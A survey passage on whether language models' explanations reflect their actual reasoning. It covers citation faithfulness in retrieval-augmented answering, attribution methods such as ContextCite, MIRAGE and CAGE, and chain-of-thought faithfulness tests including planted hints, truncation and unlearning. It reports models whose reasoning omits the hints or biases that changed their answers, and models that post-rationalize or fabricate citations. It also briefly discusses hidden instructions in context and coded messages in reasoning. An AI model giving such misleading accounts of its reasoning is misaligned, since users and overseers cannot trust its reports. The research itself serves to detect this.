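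Researchers usually score a system's tree by comparing its starting facts, steps and intermediate conclusions with those in the annotators' tree. Suppose the annotators' tree uses four facts and three steps. A system uses the same facts and the same first step, but then goes directly from that step's conclusion and the other two facts to the final conclusion. Its facts match perfectly, but only one of its two steps does, so its F1 for steps is 0.4, even though the shorter argument is just as valid. The score measures agreement with one human argument, so it doesn't show how the model chose its answer.

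In most of this work, the model didn't choose an answer. *METGEN* (2022) describes a system that starts from a set of sentences and a hypothesis, which is the question and its answer rewritten as a statement. The system discards sentences that seem irrelevant, then builds a proof tree by repeatedly combining statements into new ones, keeping only the most promising partial trees. It stops when it has proved the hypothesis or reached a limit on the number of steps. Because the answer is an input, the tree is an argument for that answer and can't explain how a separate model reached it.

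A system could try to build a proof tree for every answer choice and pick the choice with the best proof. The winning tree would then help determine the answer, and a reader could dispute a specific step. But neural networks would still generate and score the steps, so the tree would not explain why the system accepted a bad step or preferred one proof to another.

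## Do the sources that a language model cites explain its answer?

A language model that answers from retrieved documents often cites sources for its statements, much as a HotpotQA model selects supporting sentences. Whether a source supports a statement is a separate question from whether the model used the source to write it. Most research has measured support, because a reader can check it, and recent models often cite sources that don't support their statements. Finding out which sources a model used requires experiments on the model. Asking the model mostly doesn't work, although a paper from October 2026 suggests that training can help.

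### Supporting a statement and causing it

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the difference between a correct citation and a faithful one with the question "What is the capital of Germany?". A model retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife, and it answers "Berlin". It may have taken the answer from the first document, or it may have remembered it from training and then looked for a document that mentions Berlin, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. If it cites the first document, the output is the same either way, so a reader who checks the source can't tell which happened.

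A source can also cause a statement without supporting it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. A search for the cause of the false statement would lead to the misread fact, even though a search for supporting sources would find nothing.

| | The source supports the statement | The source does not support it |
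|---|---|---|
| The model used the source | It reads that Berlin is the capital and says so | It misreads the source |
| The model did not use the source | It remembers the capital, then cites a document that agrees | It remembers the capital, then cites the document about nightlife |

Some systems write the whole answer and then search separately for sources to attach. Wallat and colleagues note that these citations can't reflect how the model reached its answer. Citations that a model writes along with its answer might reflect this, but they aren't guaranteed to.

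### How researchers measure support

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) judge whether web pages support a statement by a standard that Rashkin and colleagues call "attributable to identified sources". A statement, understood in the context of the question and the rest of the answer, meets this standard if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to these web pages, [statement]". A false statement can meet the standard if the web pages are wrong.

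Two scores follow from this. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that have full support from their citations. Liu and colleagues count every statement about the outside world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{part}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations, and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{\text{part}}$ is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

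Suppose an answer about a dishwasher has three sentences. The first says that the warranty lasts two years and excludes floods, and it cites one page that gives the length and another that gives the exclusion. The second says that repairs take a week and cites a page that doesn't mention repairs. The third says that customers can register online and has no citation. Only one of the three sentences is fully supported by its citations, so recall is 1/3. Two of the three citations help support their sentence, so precision is 2/3. Both scores are needed because an answer that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

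Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write their own responses (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) in February and March 2023, and had 34 people judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made their citations accurate even when the text had little to do with the question. When a sentence is copied, the cited page supports it and is probably also where the model got it.

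Human judges are expensive, so researchers often check citations with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. A citation passes if the model predicts that the source implies the statement. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used an entailment model called TRUE. On answers in five languages other than English, its predictions matched human judgments 68.0% of the time, or 84.2% after translation into English. Checking one document at a time can also fail on multi-hop questions, where no single document implies the answer, so some evaluations join the cited documents before checking them.

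An entailment model can also wrongly count similar wording as support. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a language model writes that people can prevent false alarms by entering a code on a keypad. The entailment model TRUE accepted the citation, although according to the cited document, the code only stops the siren once it has gone off.

### Recent figures on support

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as deep research agents, which run many web searches and write a long report. A program collected each citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the statement that cited it, and whether the page supported the statement's facts. The table shows half of the models.

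| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who sees that a cited page is on the right topic has therefore learned little about whether it supports the claim. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

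The exact percentages are less certain than this pattern. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, so a citation intended for one sentence can produce several failures. Onweller and colleagues drew on a set of 130 questions, but each model in the main comparison appears to have answered only 30, because the rates at which models produced a usable report are all multiples of one thirtieth.

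Other recent figures vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracies of 40% to 68% for three generative search engines in August 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Its own results suggest that 3% to 13% of the web addresses models cite are fabricated. These studies use different questions and judges, and none repeats the 2023 human evaluation, so they can't show whether citations have improved since then. They do show that models still commonly cite sources that don't support their claims.

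### Planting a phrase to test citations

Even a citation that fully supports a statement may be a post-rationalization, where the cited document did not influence what the model wrote. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. They derive two tests from this definition. Changing the relevant fact in a cited document should change the statement or lead the model to rely on something else, such as another document or its memory. Adding an irrelevant document should not change the citations if the answer stays the same.

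They ran the test with irrelevant material on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each question. The researchers took a phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. Then they ran the model again to see whether it would cite the altered document for that phrase. The phrases averaged only two to four tokens, so they gave no information.

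The original phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. When the researchers had planted it in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The figure was 57% for documents that the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for another statement.

Wallat and colleagues summarize the result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but the 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation under one condition. It isn't the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful, which can't be calculated from this experiment.

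The results are good evidence that Command R+ chose its citations partly by matching words. They are weaker evidence that it answered from memory, because a model could take the answer from the right document and still cite another that contains the same words. Cohere's prompt also has the model write an answer without citations before it writes one with them, which may encourage word matching. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added phrase doesn't change how the model produces its answer, and that they tested only one model. Changing the fact in the cited document would have tested directly whether the answer depended on that document.

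### ContextCite: removing random sets of sentences

Context attribution ignores the model's own citations and measures which parts of the context changed its answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, works much like LIME but removes sentences of the context instead of words of a question. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the question with the full context, and a program splits the context into sentences.
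2. The program removes a random set of sentences, with every possible set equally likely, and computes how probable the original answer is now. The model doesn't write a new answer.
3. The program repeats this for, say, 32 random sets.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the answer's probability from which sentences are present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The linear model has the form

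$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, and $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The left side is called the logit. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but a logit can take any value, which makes it easier to predict with a sum. The fit also penalizes non-zero weights, as Templeton's word equations did. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets the program get by with few runs. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

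Suppose a model writes that a warranty excludes floods, and two sentences in its context each say so. The probabilities below are invented.

| Sentences present | Probability of the statement | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Either one | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Leave-one-out would give each sentence a score of only 0.02. Comprehensiveness has the same problem when a passage repeats itself. ContextCite sometimes removes both sentences together, so it detects that they matter. With all four combinations weighted equally and no penalty, each sentence gets a score of 2.57. But the linear model, like LIME's, only adds up separate effects, so it predicts a probability of 0.69 when only one sentence is present, while the actual probability is 0.88.

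If the model had learned the warranty terms in training, the statement would stay probable without either sentence, and both scores would be close to zero. ContextCite can therefore indicate that an answer didn't depend on the context. But it can't show whether the model ignored the sentence or read it and would have given the same answer without it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on two question-answering data sets and a set of news summaries. They measured how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the ranking of effects from removing random sets of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite did at least as well as leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention weights came close for Llama but did badly for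 Phi. Both tests involve removing sentences, which favours a method that does the same, just as *ERASER*'s tests favoured LIME.

Two other results are more persuasive because the tests don't repeat ContextCite's own procedure. When instructions hidden in the context made the model give a wrong response, ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time. Llama was also better at recognizing its mistakes when it was shown only the sentences ContextCite had picked out and asked whether its answer was correct than when it saw the whole context. This second test combines the two questions, since ContextCite finds the text that led to a statement and the model then checks whether that text supports it.

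### MIRAGE: using the model's internals

ContextCite has to run the model dozens of times. Qi and colleagues' method, MIRAGE, takes fewer runs but needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

The program first finds the answer tokens that depend on the documents. At each position in the answer, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the documents, keeping the question and the preceding answer tokens the same. In "The singer was Matt Monro", removing the documents might barely change the probabilities of the words "The singer was" but make "Matt" much less likely. The program keeps the tokens with unusually large differences.

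It then looks for the parts of the documents that are responsible. Suppose that the model would have written "Shirley" instead of "Matt" if it had no documents. The program computes how sensitive the difference between the two probabilities is to each token in the documents:

$$a_j = \bigl\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\bigl(p(\text{Matt}) - p(\text{Shirley})\bigr) \bigr\rVert_2$$

where $c_j$ is the embedding of the $j$th token in the documents. It selects the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. Comparing "Matt" with "Shirley" focuses the scores on what made the model choose one name over the other, and not on what made it write a name at all.

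TRUE wrongly accepted the answer about the keypad, but MIRAGE cited no document for it. In another case, the model cited nothing for two sentences that came from a document on library security strips, and MIRAGE supplied the citation.

Qi and colleagues' main results measure whether the cited documents support the answer, not whether the model used them. On short answers, MIRAGE's citations agreed with human judges 83.4% of the time without any tuning, about as often as TRUE's did with translation. On longer answers to questions from Reddit, they used TRUE to score the citations. MIRAGE had an F1 of 45.6 for the model Zephyr, compared with 30.6 for the model's own citations. For LLaMA 2, the scores were 27.6 and 26.0. If the model answered from memory, MIRAGE ought to cite nothing, but that would count as an error in these tests whenever one of the documents happened to support the answer.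 Qi and colleagues say that they did not set out to show which method is the most faithful. MIRAGE also has the weaknesses of the plain gradient.

### CAGE: following influence through intermediate text

Many language models write out intermediate steps before their answer, which causes a problem for context attribution. *MorehopQA*, a set of multi-hop questions, includes one about the director of a 2004 film in which Kam Heskin plays Paige Morgan. The model must count the letters between the first and last letters of the director's first name. It might first write that the film is *The Prince and Me*, then that its director is Martha Coolidge, and finally that the answer is 4, for "arth". Since the model has already written "Martha" before it writes "4", the answer may hardly depend directly on the documents.

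Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that most methods count only the direct influence of the prompt on each generated sentence. Their method, CAGE, also counts influence that passes through earlier generated sentences. It applies an existing attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring both the prompt and everything the model wrote before it. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1.

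The table shows invented scores for the question about Heskin but omits the question itself. The prompt contains one sentence about Heskin's role in the film and one about the film's director.

| Generated sentence | Direct influence of the sentence about Heskin | Direct influence of the sentence about the director | Direct influence of earlier generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is *The Prince and Me*. | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
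| Its director is Martha Coolidge. | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 from the film's name |
| The answer is 4 letters. | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 from the director's name |

Counting direct influence alone, the sentence about Heskin has no influence on the answer. CAGE multiplies the scores along each path and adds up the paths. The total influence of the Heskin sentence on the naming of the director is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.46. Its influence on the answer is then 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.37, and the other 0.63 goes to the sentence about the director. For a text of any length, the program can calculate all the totals at once:

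$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ is the table of direct influences, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $Y$ is the table of total influences.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on 500 *MorehopQA* questions with a deletion test like Zhuo and Ge's, masking the prompt's sentences in order of their scores. Lower figures are better. The first number in each pair is for direct influence alone, and the second is for CAGE.

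| Underlying method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 → 0.412 | 0.395 → 0.361 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 → 0.418 | 0.383 → 0.369 |
| Context length probing (change in all next-token probabilities) | 0.332 → 0.320 | 0.249 → 0.236 |
| ReAGent (replaces text with plausible alternatives) | 0.358 → 0.319 | 0.307 → 0.233 |
| Masking one sentence at a time | 0.341 → 0.307 | 0.305 → 0.230 |

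CAGE improved every result here and on a second measure. But the choice of underlying method matters at least as much, since integrated gradients with CAGE still did worse than any of the last three methods without it. Walker and Ewetz also report an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134% on arithmetic problems, where they measured how evenly the scores covered the sentences needed for the answer. They did not compare CAGE with ContextCite.

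The method's assumptions limit what it can explain. Discarding negative scores hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Making the scores add up to 1 is a bigger problem here, because it always gives the prompt all the credit. If the model used what it learned in training to name the director of *The Prince and Me* and ignored the documents, CAGE would still divide the whole answer among the sentences of the prompt. The scores can show which parts of the prompt mattered most, but not whether the prompt mattered much at all. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not a direct account of the model's computation.

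### Asking the model what it relied on

All of these methods need extra computation, and users of commercial systems rarely see their results. A simpler option is to have the model state what it relied on at the end of its answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether such statements are accurate, mostly using questions that included a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is Sydney, but I'm really not sure."

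They ran the model four more times without the suggestion to find out whether it mattered. They call a suggestion influential if the model gives the suggested answer when it sees the suggestion, but in at most one of the four runs without it. A suggestion is non-influential if the model doesn't give the suggested answer when it sees the suggestion, or if it also gives that answer in at least three of the four runs without it. They excluded the cases in between. For example, if a user suggests Canberra as the capital of Australia and the model would have given that answer anyway, it is accurate to say that the model relied on nothing.

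A model can make two kinds of error. The omission rate is the share of influential suggestions that it fails to mention. The false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential suggestions that it claims to have relied on. Balanced accuracy combines them:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate}}{2}$$

A model scores 0.50 if it always mentions the suggestion, never mentions it, or mentions it at random. The table shows results on 1,708 questions for some of the eleven commercial models that Zhou and colleagues tested and for three smaller open models before and after training.

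| Model | Omission rate | False-attribution rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, before → after | 94% → 32% | 1% → 10% | 0.53 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, before → after | 44% → 26% | 19% → 12% | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before → after | 78% → 25% | 15% → 15% | 0.53 → 0.80 |

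Nine of the eleven commercial models mentioned an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini mentioned most influential suggestions, but it mentioned non-influential ones almost as often, so its mentions gave little indication of which suggestions had influenced its answers.

The training uses the same comparison, in which the model answers a question with some outside information and then without it. A program keeps the model's reasoning and answer but replaces the final statement with a correct one, and the model learns from the corrected responses. Zhou and colleagues call this counterfactual training because the labels depend on what the model would have answered without the outside information. On a smaller test set of 105 questions, it reduced Qwen3-8B's omission rate from 100% to 14%, while false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. When the researchers trained the model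 on statements shuffled between examples, its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50, so the improvement came from the correct labels. The accuracy of its final statements also stayed at chance when they trained it to acknowledge the suggestion only in its written reasoning.

These scores are somewhat inflated, because a model rarely gives a wrong answer that the user has suggested unless the suggestion influenced it. A rule that mentions the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it therefore scores between 0.76 and 0.89 overall, without examining the model. A fairer test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule scores 0.50. On the small test set, training raised balanced accuracy on these answers from 0.49 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.64 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-R1-7B. The trained models had learned something about when they depended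 on a suggestion, though they were still often wrong.

The results on information other than users' suggestions matter more for citations, because a user's suggestion is not a retrieved document. The training also included retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI system. On science questions with passages that argue for a wrong answer, the training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. On tool outputs, such as the top result of a web search, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.84. But when the researchers trained the model only on users' suggestions, its accuracy on tool outputs fell to 0.53, because it had learned to mention only suggestions. Accuracy barely improved on notes in the system prompt, which the training didn't cover.

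Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models can observe their own workings. A model might instead learn to guess from a question's difficulty whether it could have answered without help. Their definition also counts a document as non-influential if it only confirmed the answer the model would have given anyway. A model could therefore be right to report that it "relied on nothing" when naming the capital of Germany, and also right to cite the document about the capital, because the report covers only what changed the answer, while the citation shows readers where to check it. They warn that users may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge, and for important decisions they recommend rerunning the model without each piece of information.

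## Does a model's written reasoning show why it gave its answer?

Zhou and colleagues had models end an answer with a short statement of what they had relied on. Language models also write much longer accounts that explain their answers step by step in ordinary sentences. Tests since 2023 have found that these accounts often omit something that changed the answer, but also that the written steps sometimes affect the answer. Researchers therefore disagree about how much an omission counts against the rest of the account.

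### Before the answer or after it

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected people's explanations for the answers to commonsense questions and trained language models to write similar ones. The collection, Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), is an early data set of this kind, and DeYoung and colleagues later used it in *ERASER*. Using the generated explanations during training and answering improved on the best earlier result on CommonsenseQA by 10%, but a gain in average accuracy doesn't show why a model gave any one answer.

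Like FiD-Ex's evidence sentences, an explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have caused the answer. It could still be accurate, but the model can also make up a reason that fits. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, studied a system for questions about images in which one module answers and another explains. The explaining module receives the question and the predicted answer, and can write a convincing rationale from those alone. For example, it could write "She is holding a phone because there is a small flat object in her hand" without using the image. Ambsdorf removed these inputs step by step, so that the module had to use what the answering module had computed. On one data set, the words that mattered for the explanation then became more similar to those that mattered for the answer. The same change didn't appear for the images, or on a second data set.

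A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the reasoning is part of the input when it writes the answer. The reasoning can therefore help cause the answer, but it doesn't have to. For example, a model that knows the capital of France may write "Paris" whatever reasoning comes first.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test, introduced by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, adds something to the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checks whether the reasoning mentions the addition. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the test with the question "3! equals what? (A) 3 or (B) 6?"

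Without a hint, the model writes that 3! is 1 × 2 × 3, which is 6, and chooses B. The researcher then asks the same question but adds that the suggested answer is A. There are three possible results:

- The model still chooses B. The hint had no visible effect, so the test doesn't count this question.
- The model chooses A and writes that it is following the suggestion. The test counts the reasoning as faithful.
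- The model chooses A and writes only "3! = 3. So the answer is (A)." The test counts the reasoning as unfaithful, because the suggestion changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it.

In some of Turpin and colleagues' prompts, the hint was that the correct answer to every worked example was A. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used three other kinds of hint: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours an answer, a label in the question's metadata, and black squares next to an answer. They tested three small models on three sets of multi-hop questions, and another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. The test classed at least 80% of the reasoning chains as unfaithful for every combination of model, question set and hint, and nearly all of them when the hint was the metadata label or the black squares.

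Models trained to reason at length explain their answers somewhat more faithfully. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that these models still rarely mention the hints that influenced them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another comparison, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without this training, but it used only one benchmark and only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

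The hint test is convincing because the researcher knows what changed the answer. But a chain that mentions the professor could still be wrong about everything else, and the test doesn't work on ordinary questions, which have no planted hint. An answer might also change just because the prompt is different. Researchers could measure how often that happens by adding a neutral sentence, such as one saying that a professor finds the question interesting, much as Mudrakarta and colleagues did with harmless prefixes.

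### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept each question the same and changed the model's written reasoning. The researchers, at Anthropic, mostly used a model with 175 billion parameters. For each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, they collected 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences.

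In the first test, the model answered from truncated versions of each chain of reasoning, each ending one sentence later than the last. If the model gives the same answer with none of its reasoning as with all of it, the answer was probably, in effect, settled before the model wrote the reasoning.

In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. It had evidently used the altered figure, although the question still gave the correct one.

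Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the chain came before the cut or the mistake. They reported the area above this curve, which is 0 if the answer never changes and larger the more often it changes.

| Task | Area, cutting | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
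| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra but less than 10% of the time on the science questions, so for most science questions the model would have given the same answer without writing anything. Tasks where the answers depended more on the reasoning didn't always gain more accuracy from it. The answers depended on the reasoning more on LogiQA than on any other task except algebra, but accuracy there rose by only one point.

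Two further tests checked whether the reasoning helps for some reason other than its content. Writing more text gives a model more computation before it answers, so Lanham and colleagues replaced the chains with strings of dots, but the dots did not raise accuracy. The wording could also contain a code, like the one a selector could use to pass an answer to a predictor. Accuracy stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the reasoning without seeing the question, so such a code is unlikely.

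Larger models depended on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the answer changed less often when the problems were easier or the model was larger. These models are from 2023, but the likely explanation still applies, which is that written reasoning makes little difference when a model can already answer the question without it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that answers depended more on the reasoning when the model split the question into subquestions. Corrupting this reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought.

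These results measure whether the answer depends on the text, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness. A model might know that 3! is 6 because 1 × 2 × 3 is 6, write exactly that, and give the same answer without the text. The chain would be an accurate account of the model's reasoning even though the answer didn't depend on it. The last sentence of a chain also usually states the answer, so cutting it off could change the output even if the earlier steps had no effect. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model reasoned.

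### Erasing a step from the model

If a researcher deletes a sentence such as "Dallas is in Texas" from a model's written reasoning, the model can still supply the fact from its parameters. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the parameters to make the model unlearn the information in a reasoning step.

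The model first writes a chain of thought, which a program splits into sentences. For each sentence separately, the program trains a copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less likely, updating only the layers thought to store facts. The altered copy then answers the question directly, without writing any reasoning. If erasing any one sentence changes the answer, the whole chain counts as faithful. Each sentence also gets its own score,

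$$p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)})$$

where $M$ is the original model, $M^{(i)}$ is the copy without sentence $i$, and $y$ is the original answer. If confidence in the answer falls from 0.80 to 0.35, that sentence scores 0.45.

This only makes sense if the training removes the right thing and little else. The training made the target sentences 19% to 72% less likely on average, depending on the model and the data set. The altered copies matched the original's answers on about 95% to 99% of other questions from the same data set, and their scores on a general exam hardly changed.

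Each cell below gives two percentages of reasoning chains that counted as faithful. The first comes from a test that erases a step from the model's parameters, and the second from a test that writes a mistake into the text.

| Model | ARC Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
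| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Erasing a step usually identifies more chains as faithful than adding mistakes to the text does, especially on science questions, where models often ignore the mistakes. Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. The erasure may have failed, or the model may have had another valid route to the answer.

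Some of the changes may be accidental, however. On StrategyQA, the altered copies of Llama 3 8B changed their answers to 4.3% of other questions. A chain passes if erasing any one of its roughly five steps changes the answer. If accidental changes were independent, about 20% of chains would pass by chance, and 31% actually passed. For Llama 3.2 3B, the same calculation gives about 15%, far below the 71% that passed. Erasing random sentences from other chains and counting how often the answer changes would give a better estimate of the chance rate.

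The method also leaves out questions where writing the steps changed the model's answer. For the remaining questions, it can show that the model uses the knowledge in a step when it answers directly.

Tutek and colleagues then asked people how well each step supported the answer. These ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the steps' scores, so a reader who looks for the most convincing step will often miss the one that most influenced the model's answer.

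### Comparing what the model mentions with what matters

Hint tests check for one planted influence. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead test for influences already in the question. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good qualities. Over 100 runs, the model chose B 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills or character in 85% of cases, age in 62% and gender in none. When Matton and colleagues swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose B 30% of the time.

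To do this systematically, they have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and write versions in which one concept has a different value or is missing. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The effect of a concept $C$ is how far the answers move, averaged over the versions:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_v)\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

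Here $x$ is the original question, $V$ is the set of alternative values, $x_v$ is the question with value $v$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities. The difference is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. For the nursing question, a change from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30% gives 0.42. The second number is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, which is 0 for gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across the question's concepts.

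The next table shows the results for a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to pick which of them is "generally incompetent" or answer that it can't tell. Each cell gives the effect on the answer, then the rate of mention.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
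|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models nearly always declined to choose. The two GPT models gave the ambiguity of the question as the reason. But when the researchers removed the men's incomes, which left the question just as ambiguous, both models often picked the man who had asked for help. Apparently the mention of income had led them to decline because of their training against stereotyping, and their explanations left this out.

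The rows are more informative than the scores. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 although it almost never mentioned wealth, which had a large effect. For Claude, no concept had much effect, so a correlation had little to measure. Across 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error overlap widely.

The scores were lower on 30 medical exam questions, ranging from 0.30 to 0.50. In one question, a cheerleader collapses and then refuses treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

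### Are these tests of consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank object that nearly all such tests measure only self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The tests compare one output with another, and different parts of the network could produce an answer and an explanation that agree with each other and respond sensibly to every edit.

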